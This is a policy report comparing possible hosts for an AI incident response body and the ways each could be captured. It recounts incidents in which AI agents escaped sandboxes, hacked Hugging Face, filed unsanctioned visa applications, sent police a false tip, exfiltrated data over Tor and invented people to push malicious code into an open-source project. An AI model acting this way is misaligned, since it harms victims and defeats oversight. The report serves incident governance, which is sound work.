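# Who should host and fund an AI incident response body, and how it could be captured

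## What an AI incident response body does and what capture means

An AI incident response body is an organisation that receives reports when advanced AI systems fail or act outside their instructions, analyses them, warns others at risk and coordinates the response. Computer security has had such organisations since the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) was founded at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. In AI, developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), a handful of nonprofits and some government agencies each do part of this work. Bringing the parts together in one body requires choosing a source of funding and a host, and either choice can bias the body's later decisions. The host is the institution that the body is legally part of and whose leadership can direct it.

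### What counts as an incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which three US agencies published in October 2026, defines AI incidents. The agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), acting through its AI testing and standards centre, CAISSI; the National Security Agency (NSA), which combines signals intelligence with cybersecurity; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The paper uses "super intelligence", the US government's currently preferred term for AI.

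The agencies define a control incident as one or more AI agents taking significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits an operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep it under human oversight. An agent is an AI system that can use software tools and act on its own towards a goal. An action counts as instructed whether the instruction came from the operator or an attacker. If an outsider plants hidden commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies therefore do not treat that action as the primary cause of a control incident. A control incident does not require harm to an outsider. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

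The agencies contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. The two often overlap, but not always. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised, so a conventional computer security team would have had little to respond to.

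Even the three agencies vary slightly in how they define control incidents. In its press release on the guidance, the NSA (2026) described them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, which is narrower than the joint definition. An agent that disables its own monitoring inside a sealed test would count under the joint definition but perhaps not under the press release.

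The ten practices are voluntary and cover five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report). The three reporting practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the agencies also give developers channels to send them information about incidents and near misses, while the White House designs its own reporting process.

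### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments used for such tests, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, investigate, as Fischer and Presta recount in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened its own investigation.

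It is unclear whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", and the breach caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission interprets the term to include cybersecurity breaches, but its interpretation is not binding.

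California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026. The state's law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law mostly defines these incidents by death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, so agents that break into a company's systems and hurt nobody can fall outside the definition. New York and Illinois have passed laws, in force from the start of 2027, that set a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days but keep essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta know of no breakout so far that has clearly met the definition.

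METR could investigate because OpenAI agreed to it. GovAI says that summer's voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. No rule in California or the EU required anyone to answer those questions. The EU regime does not require an independent outside investigation, nor does it require developers to share lessons routinely with one another. A rival developer with the same weakness in its own sandboxes had to rely on the published reports to learn about it. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) concludes that the incident exposed flaws both in developers' security and in the structures that oversee developers.

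### The work, from first report to published lesson

An AI incident response body first has to receive reports, so it needs someone who can be reached and who asks for the right facts. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A known, staffed address would not have prevented the delay, but it would have given OpenAI a better place to send the report. The body must also accept reports from people other than the developer. GovAI notes that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from developers.

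Triage means deciding which reports are urgent and which belong together. CISA revised its cyber incident form in November 2026 to help with this, cutting duplicate questions and helping analysts set priorities (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). An AI incident response body could have many reports to triage. Many of the developers' own researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). There is no common severity scale yet, and NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores as an area for future work. For now, they tell each developer to set its own criteria, so two developers may grade the same event differently.

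Evidence preservation has to start almost at once. The evidence includes logs, the agent's record of its own steps, and the state of the machines it touched. Some of this can be gone a week later, because the agencies recommend single-use test infrastructure to help with containment. They therefore also ask for tamper-resistant logs. GovAI would go further and have the law specify what developers must keep.

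The next step is technical analysis, which reconstructs what the agent did and why. Analysts have to establish whether an attacker steered the agent, the sandbox had a hole, the instructions were ambiguous, or the model went past a clearly stated limit. Usually more than one of these will be true. In the visa case, a test page failed and the model also went looking for a substitute. The volume of data makes this analysis difficult. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during testing, because there is too much data for people to sift. An outside body would face the same volume, and would need comparable tools or have to trust the developer's summary.

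Warning others at risk is the most urgent task, starting with the victims and then anyone with the same weakness. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and Google took nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Detection can also be slow. In another of Anthropic's October disclosures, a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard in early October, so most of the delay came before detection. A response body cannot see inside a developer's systems, but it can tell one developer what another has just found, which gives that developer a reason to search its logs.

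Larger incidents need more coordination. A small one may only require connecting an engineer at the developer with one at the victim. In a large one, several companies and governments have to shut down agents, revoke credentials and repair systems in a sensible order. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. The most extreme case is what Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, call loss of control, where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic. They argue for preparing emergency protocols in advance. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident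 regime* (2025) proposes that developers promptly notify a government agency, which would handle containment. The proposal is modelled on civil aviation, nuclear power and sensitive biological research.

Finally, the body publishes what it has learned. Hoefer says such a record would be used by standards bodies, insurers, courts, and evaluators looking for behaviour to test. He also points out that a candid account of what failed, and of who knew about it and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to an engineer. Developers will consider this when deciding how much to tell the body at intake.

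### Neighbouring institutions

A regulator writes or applies binding rules and can penalise those who break them. A response body doesn't need these powers, and people disagree about whether it should have any. A model evaluator, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests systems to find out what they can do, mostly before anything has gone wrong. A public incident database collects accounts of failures, usually from news reports, and its editors are not expected to be on call to contact victims.

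Official vocabulary has begun to reflect some of these differences. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority. It puts incident response under a separate heading. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also lists incident response as a government capacity separate from situational awareness and policymaking. One organisation may hold several of these roles, and most of the candidate hosts already hold at least one, which creates many of the conflicts of interest.

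### Capture

Capture is a lasting bias in a body's decisions towards the interests of those it oversees, those who fund it or those who command it. The word usually describes regulators that come to serve the industry they regulate. The definition here is broader because an incident response body's files would interest governments as much as companies.

The familiar source of capture is the firms that the body oversees. A developer whose agent has hacked another company would like a low severity grade, a narrow inquiry, and a finding that blames a faulty sandbox more than the model. Security agencies may want to keep some of a report's findings to themselves, such as an unknown way into widely used software or what a model can do in an attack. Political leaders may want an ally's failure kept quiet or a critic's failure made public quickly. Because these groups can push the body in different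 directions, preventing capture is harder than keeping industry at a distance. A body that refuses developers' money will probably depend on government funding, which makes it easier for ministers to pressure.

The word "lasting" in the definition matters because outsiders can learn very little from a single decision. A three-week delay in publishing may protect a developer's reputation, or it may give victims time to repair their systems. An understaffed body also publishes late and says little. Telling these apart would require a record of many decisions, which nobody has for AI. The record would need to show how long the body took to issue warnings about different developers, how it graded similar events, and whether it treated those who paid more gently than those who did not.

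Formal independence consists of protections that a lawyer could verify from documents, such as a founding law that forbids outside direction, a director with a fixed term whom no minister can dismiss at will, and a budget that does not come up for renewal after every unwelcome report. Independence in practice means that staff reach and publish findings that hurt their host or funder. A body can have either kind without the other. A government unit with no legal protection may work freely for years while no minister cares about its subject, then lose that freedom when an incident gets a minister's attention. A legally separate organisation may depend heavily on the firm it examines.

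The Hugging Face case is an example of such dependence, because METR needed OpenAI's consent to investigate even though OpenAI does not own it. Johnson reports that critics say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known nonprofits, including METR and Redwood Research, to test models and respond to incidents. These critics ask why the companies do not use established incident response firms. METR's dependence does not establish that it softened anything, and a commercial firm working for the developer would hardly be more independent.

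A host, a funder or an overseen firm can act on the body through five levers:

- Budget: a funder can cut, delay or earmark money, and staff who expect a hard renewal may trim a report without anyone asking them to.
- Appointments: whoever chooses and removes the director influences which cases the body takes up.
- Access to information: a developer can limit the logs it hands over, and an agency can classify them.
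- Control of publication: a right to review a draft can become a right to delay it, and for a warning delay may be as good as suppression.
- Future jobs: an analyst who hopes to work for a developer or an agency has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

A developer that doesn't fund the body or sit on its board can still influence it through access and jobs. No founding statute removes either entirely, although a legal power to demand records would weaken the developer's control over access.

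### Six possible hosts

A civilian government institute, such as CAISI or UK AISI, could add incident response to its existing work of testing models. A security or intelligence agency, such as the NSA, could combine developers' reports with secret intelligence on attackers' activities. A university research centre could do the job as CERT/CC does, with technical staff outside government and a long-term government sponsor. Developers could set up an industry association, funded by membership fees, to share reports with each other, as firms in other sectors do through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A self-regulatory organisation would also be private and usually funded by industry, but it would write and enforce rules under a government agency's supervision. An international network or organisation would connect national bodies so that a warning from one country could reach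 the others in time.

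## A civilian government institute as host

The British and American governments already employ people to test the most advanced AI models, at UK AISI and CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026) respectively. Either government could also make its testers responsible for incident response.

### The case for an existing institute

Supporters first argue that a government institute is accountable to the public. Rishi Sunak, who set up UK AISI as prime minister, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", and that the job belongs to democratic institutions. A minister answers to Parliament for what UK AISI does, but nobody does so for a nonprofit such as METR. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) similarly argues that decisions about which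 AI risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

The institute also has staff and access that a new body would need years to build. It employs more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers let it test models before release and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. This access would save time in an incident. Analysts who already have the model running can repeat the failed task and see whether the agent misbehaves again, while an outsider would first have to negotiate access with the developer.

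UK AISI can reach ministers quickly. On 29 November 2026 its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that companies were using AI to build their next models. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute also tells applicants that some posts require security clearance, up to the UK's Developed Vetting level. A response body would need cleared staff whenever a report pointed to a hostile state.

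CAISSI has a weaker claim on this last point. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's mandate as leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which hold the classified material themselves.

### Legal basis, money and staff

UK AISI is a research organisation inside a government department and has no statutory powers. That department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Burnham merged DSIT with the business and trade department and moved digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). UK AISI's website still listed DSIT as its parent department at the start of December.

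CAISSI is part of NIST, which belongs to the US Commerce Department. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025. The decision was his own, and the centre has no founding statute, although the House Science Committee (2026) drafted one in June 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the centre's director resigned in July after three months in the job.

Both institutes work with developers by consent. CAISI makes agreements with them, beginning with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. UK AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, among other arrangements. It is unclear how much UK AISI learns from developers. It claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but according to The New York Times its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. An investigator would want that information when trying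 to explain why an agent went past its instructions.

UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year (about $88 million), while CAISSI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The £360 million that The New York Times cites for UK AISI appears to cover several years. UK AISI has about 200 staff, according to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. NIST's description of CAISSI gives no headcount. When the Commerce Department reorganised the US centre in 2025, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, said in ARI's *Commerce transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that lawmakers still had to give it "sufficient resources and authority".

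Neither government designed its institute to respond to emergencies at any hour. Evaluators can schedule their work because developers tell them when a model is coming. CAISSI's mandate lists six tasks, including writing guidelines, testing models and assessing foreign systems, but handling incidents is not one of them. Britain has only begun to work on incident response. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing cyber arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ, are studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government expects that a major incident of this kind could spread faster and wider than the emergencies it usually plans for.

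A small incident desk staffed around the clock would need roughly 15 people. It would have three posts, for taking reports, analysing them and contacting victims, and keeping one post filled for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people once leave and sickness are counted. If each person cost $250,000 a year with overheads, the desk would cost $3.75 million a year, more than a third of CAISSI's budget. UK AISI could find 15 people among its 200, though it would have to take some of them off testing.

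### The proposal for a larger US centre

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes closing the gap by turning the US centre into a much bigger "CAISI+", still inside the Commerce Department. This would cost an estimated $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Even the low end of the annual range is more than six times CAISI's current funding, though it is below UK AISI's budget.

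The memo gives the centre an explicit emergency role. Its director would become, by statute, the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could submit threat assessments to the President's Daily Brief, call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees and issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through the channels the government uses for terrorism. All of these channels lead to the White House, but a company in Hugging Face's position would also need a warning, and the memo includes no duty to give it one. The centre would have a directorate for emergency response, but the memo's staffing breakdown, which covers research, security testing, policy and support, has no separate share for that work.

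Secure computing is central to the plan. The centre would need a cluster of perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, cut off from outside networks and able to resist theft by a hostile state. Its staff could then hold a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, on government machines. After an incident, they could study the model that caused it without using the developer's systems. The most secret work would still depend on other departments. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the memo by the think tank IAPS, mentions classified computing jobs that the Commerce Department cannot originate.

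Emergency response would come late, because the memo suggests building up evaluation first and puts full capacity at 18 months or more after the start. The White House would later study the hardest legal question, whether the centre needs an incident reporting system backed by subpoena powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Until Congress acted, CAISI+ would have to negotiate emergency access to models under voluntary agreements. The memo also suggests that partnerships with technology companies could offset some of the costs, but this would weaken one of the main attractions of a public host, its independence from developers' money.

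### UK AISI's own incident

In July 2026 UK AISI responded to an incident that its own testers had caused. They were running agents on two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. They had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. On the morning of 28 July the security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

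They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the change. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

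UK AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had contacted. It also approached METR about an independent review. The story was public by 4 August, in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That took a week, whereas OpenAI waited a month before emailing the Australian government about the Medicare portal.

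This is good evidence that UK AISI can contain an incident and warn people once it knows about one, but weaker evidence that it can detect one. The activity began on Saturday 25 July and went on for three days before anyone noticed. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. An agent that had not used Tor might have gone on longer. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection after the fact "will not be enough". UK AISI also owned the machines and held every transcript, and it would have neither the machines nor the transcripts if the same thing happened inside a developer.

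The incident also exposed a conflict of interest. The testers had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet, and OpenAI notes that UK AISI identifies this as a possible cause. UK AISI admits that it was slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved. If UK AISI had hosted the response body, the body's staff would have had to decide how much to blame their own employer and how much to blame Anthropic's model. Asking METR for a review was sensible, but it was voluntary, and UK AISI was still negotiating the scope when it published. A host that also runs dangerous tests would need a standing rule to refer such cases elsewhere.

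UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October, after adding live monitoring and tighter internet controls with support from the NCSC (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### Dependence on developers' goodwill

Critics' main objection is that a testing institute needs developers to keep giving it their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) otherwise praises UK AISI, but points out that it cannot compel access and relies on companies' goodwill. If UK AISI also ran incident response, a harsh report on a developer's failure could lead that developer to withhold its new model a month later, and staff would know this even if nobody threatened them.

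Little evidence suggests that UK AISI has been lenient with developers. Its August report named both companies' models and counted the actions of each. It has also found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But it keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders can't tell what it has left out.

There is better evidence that access can disappear. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The White House wanted to secure American systems first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold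 Models From British Testers* (2026). It dropped the request in October, in what The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) called a softer stance on international safety work. Access was interrupted for 17 days. A delay that long is awkward for a tester and could be disastrous for a body trying to work out what an escaped agent is doing. The episode shows that a foreign government, as well as a company, can cut off access. It does not prove the critics' point about self-censorship, because the developers were not punishing UK AISI for anything it had published.

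CAISI has a further reason to be gentle with American developers. Its mandate is to serve as industry's main point of contact in the US government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Foreign regulators could cite an honest report on an American model's failure as a reason for such rules.

Supporters reply that a law could replace goodwill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the British government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The Commons committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access and mandatory incident reporting. A legal right of access would remove an institute's most obvious reason to avoid offending a developer.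 It would work better for CAISSI than for UK AISI because, as the committee acknowledges, companies in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A developer compelled by law might also hand over only what the law requires, and stop volunteering the engineers' time and informal explanations that investigators need.

### Two offices that already receive reports by law

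The European Commission's AI Office is a civilian body that has the powers UK AISI lacks. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to it without undue delay. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers meant the AI Office could investigate the Hugging Face breach without OpenAI's permission, which METR needed. Its weak point is collecting reports, because the Act defines a serious incident narrowly.

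California's Office of Emergency Services has much less power. Under SB 53 it receives critical safety incident reports from developers and the public, and confidential summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It must review the developers' incident reports, and it can pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. From 2027 it will publish an anonymised annual summary. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, lists how the state triages incident information among the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years. The office already has a warning centre that operates day and night for wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies, which neither testing institute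 was set up to provide. But SB 53 gives it no right to examine a model or demand an agent's logs, so if a developer's report lacks detail, the office can do little more than ask for a better one.

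## A security or intelligence agency as host

Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand run their national response to cyberattacks from inside a signals intelligence agency, which intercepts foreign communications. In autumn 2026 the US government did something similar for AI by giving its intelligence chief and the Pentagon the lead on incidents. These agencies already have staff on watch overnight, employ people with security clearances and store material that hostile states want to steal. A civilian institute would have to build or borrow these capabilities.

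### The case for a security agency

A developer may not be able to tell from its logs whether somebody was steering an agent when it broke its limits, because commands hidden in a web page can look like ordinary text. An agency that already watches the group behind the page might recognise a server address and know that the group had tried the same attack on a second developer. It could then warn that developer before anyone there had noticed a problem.

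Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she argues that companies and agencies each have information the other needs. Companies need secret intelligence to learn which theoretical dangers real attackers are pursuing, and agencies need quick reports of suspicious behaviour that only the companies can see. Her example of the present disorder is June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Access returned 18 days later, after the two sides had improvised the rules without an agreed set of facts.

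Funding would be less of a problem for an intelligence agency than for a testing institute. The US national intelligence programme received more than $70 billion in each of 2023 and 2024, and a 15-person incident desk would use very little of that. The NSA already runs classified computing centres of the kind CAISI+ would have to build, though the NSA might still have to buy the chips.

Some security agencies can also act against an attacker. General Joshua Rudd heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in foreign networks. If a hostile group were running a stolen model on servers abroad, he could try to disrupt the operation, while a civilian institute could only ask someone else to do it.

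Most of these advantages apply to attacks, but the best-known AI incidents of 2026 were closer to accidents. The agents in the Hugging Face, visa and UK AISI cases exceeded their limits during tests, without an attacker directing them. Responders needed transcripts, access to the model and a phone number for the victim. Secret intelligence could have helped them rule out an attacker early, but that is a small part of the job.

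### Why four governments chose signals intelligence

| Country | Cyber centre | Host agency | Moved in or opened | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | GCHQ | October 2016 | One point of contact for businesses, with GCHQ's expertise behind it |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | July 2018 | Clear authority over a centre that several agencies had run jointly |
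| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) | October 2018 | A single source of advice in place of units in three departments |
| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre, which took in CERT NZ | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | August 2023 | One place to report, and better use of scarce specialists |

All four governments were trying to simplify how their cyber security bodies were organised. In Britain, the chancellor, George Osborne, announced the NCSC in November 2015 because businesses faced a confusing set of official bodies. The new centre absorbed CERT-UK, the national response team in the Cabinet Office, and GCHQ's own information security arm. Australia acted on a 2017 review of its intelligence agencies that also recommended giving ASD more freedom to recruit and keep technical staff. New Zealand's case is the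 closest to a choice between civilian and intelligence hosts, because CERT NZ had operated in the business ministry for six years, from 2017, before ministers moved it.

The argument from expertise is weaker for AI than it was for computer security. When Britain created the NCSC, GCHQ had more computer security specialists than any other part of government. As far as outsiders can tell, the British government's largest group of people who understand frontier models now works at UK AISI. The argument is stronger in the US, because CAISI's budget is too small to pay for many specialists.

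### Germany and France keep the two apart

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grew out of a cipher office that belonged to the foreign intelligence service. In 1991 the government made it a separate authority under the interior ministry. France set up its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, in 2009 under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, outside the intelligence services.

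ANSSI, the agency to which French companies report software flaws, has no mission to break into foreign systems. The French government's 2018 review of cyber defence defended this separation of defence from offence partly by arguing that it makes companies more willing to accept the state's help. An AI incident response body could use the same argument with foreign victims. Australia's health insurance scheme, for instance, might prefer to discuss a break-in by an American AI agent with an office that does not also collect intelligence abroad.

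Keeping the response body separate from the intelligence services slows the sharing of secret information. Germany had to set up a National Cyber Defence Centre in 2011 so that the BSI could exchange information with the police and the intelligence services, and France has its own coordination centre for cyber crises. The intelligence service still decides what to release, and its warnings may be too vague to act on. The country also has to recruit and pay two groups of specialists, which would be hard in AI because governments already struggle to recruit one.

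Separating a host agency from the intelligence services does not make it independent. German law allows the BSI, the country's cybersecurity agency, to assist the police and the intelligence services. The interior ministry, which oversees the BSI, also oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence service. In October 2022 the interior minister removed the BSI's president. An incident response body that copied the German model would still need protection for its director against dismissal by a minister.

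There is no good evidence on whether companies report more willingly to a civilian agency. German law has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the BSI since 2015, and France has a similar rule for its most important operators. British companies can generally choose whether to call the NCSC, so the number of reports in each country depends heavily on what the law requires. New Zealand moved a single service from one kind of host to the other, but its counts before and after the move would also reflect the number of attacks and how easy the form was to use.

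American experience suggests that a civilian host isn't enough to get companies to share information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 put a civilian department in charge of receiving technical warnings from companies and protected those companies from liability. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), the law's automated exchange did not increase sharing. That exchange carried items such as suspicious network addresses, so its failure is weaker evidence of whether a developer would report its own mistakes candidly.

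### The US arrangement in late 2026

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton's appointment put an intelligence chief in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

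Anthropic's visa applications became the Super Intelligence Force's first case within days. The force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). No new law accompanied the warning, and the force did not discuss one at its first formal meeting, on 15 October.

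At that meeting, the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day term (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Counted from the meeting, the term ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also created three committees, listed in Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, leads the committee on critical infrastructure. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility.

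Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, leads the third committee, on reporting and response. He has to design a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system would cover more than control incidents, since it would also include cases where a user persuades a model to ignore its safeguards. Michael kept his Pentagon post, so Anthropic would be reporting its failures to an official of a department it is in a legal dispute with.

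On 3 December the force met the six companies again and agreed dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board-level review. The controls are supposed to stop models from entering technical systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the five commitments covers the reporting system that Michael had taken on seven weeks earlier. Meanwhile, a developer could report an incident through the voluntary channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA.

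*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), a later article on a Pakistani technology site, says the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. If this is correct, the arrangement could suit routine policy business, but in an emergency it would add a step between the engineer who found the problem and the official who has to warn others.

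The force's short term is a bigger weakness. The charter's 120 days leave little time to design a system, test it and find it a permanent owner, and someone will still have to respond to incidents after February.

The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center is a possible host for an AI incident response body. It helped write the October guidance on control incidents, and the NSA lists it as part of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence contractors. It appears to be a new name for the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which the agency founded in 2023. An NSA web page about quantum computing still listed the older name in the same place in autumn 2026 (NSA, 2026).

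The centre's public work so far consists mainly of advice. The NSA's announcement recommends the incident guidance especially to network defenders in the AI and cybersecurity industries, and to those protecting national security systems in the Pentagon and the defence industry. Neither group includes, for example, the Philadelphia police or a volunteer who maintains an open-source project. The agency sometimes addresses a wider public, as it did with CISA and the White House cyber office in the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* in cryptography and cybersecurity. A response body would have to do so every week, often for victims with no connection to AI or defence.

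The centre's place inside the NSA is also uncertain. In September the agency began replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. The aim was to get intelligence to battlefields faster, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). Rudd gave his staff 30 days, and it was unclear what would happen to the Collaboration Center. On 20 October the NSA's website still showed the Collaboration Center and the Super Intelligence Security Center. A large intelligence budget protects the agency much better than it protects a small defensive unit whose work does little for battlefield commanders.

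### The proposal for a threat fusion centre

Hersman's proposal, published in the national security magazine War on the Rocks in July 2026, would create a standing AI Threat Fusion Center. Its permanent core would be a small group of experts with security clearances. The NSA would contribute technical intelligence, the CIA would contribute analysts, and the Defense Department and other agencies would exchange staff with the centre. AI companies would send people on temporary assignments. Representatives of government and the companies would govern the centre together.

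Companies would share patterns of suspicious activity, dangerous prompts and the model's answers, findings about what a model can do, and evidence that foreign actors had targeted or misused it. They would withhold proprietary information and logs that identify users. In return, the government would share intelligence on who is seeking dangerous capabilities and how. Since few company employees could get clearances, and foreign nationals could not, the centre would write less secret versions of its reports for wider use. It would also run classified tests of models and pass on warnings in a crisis.

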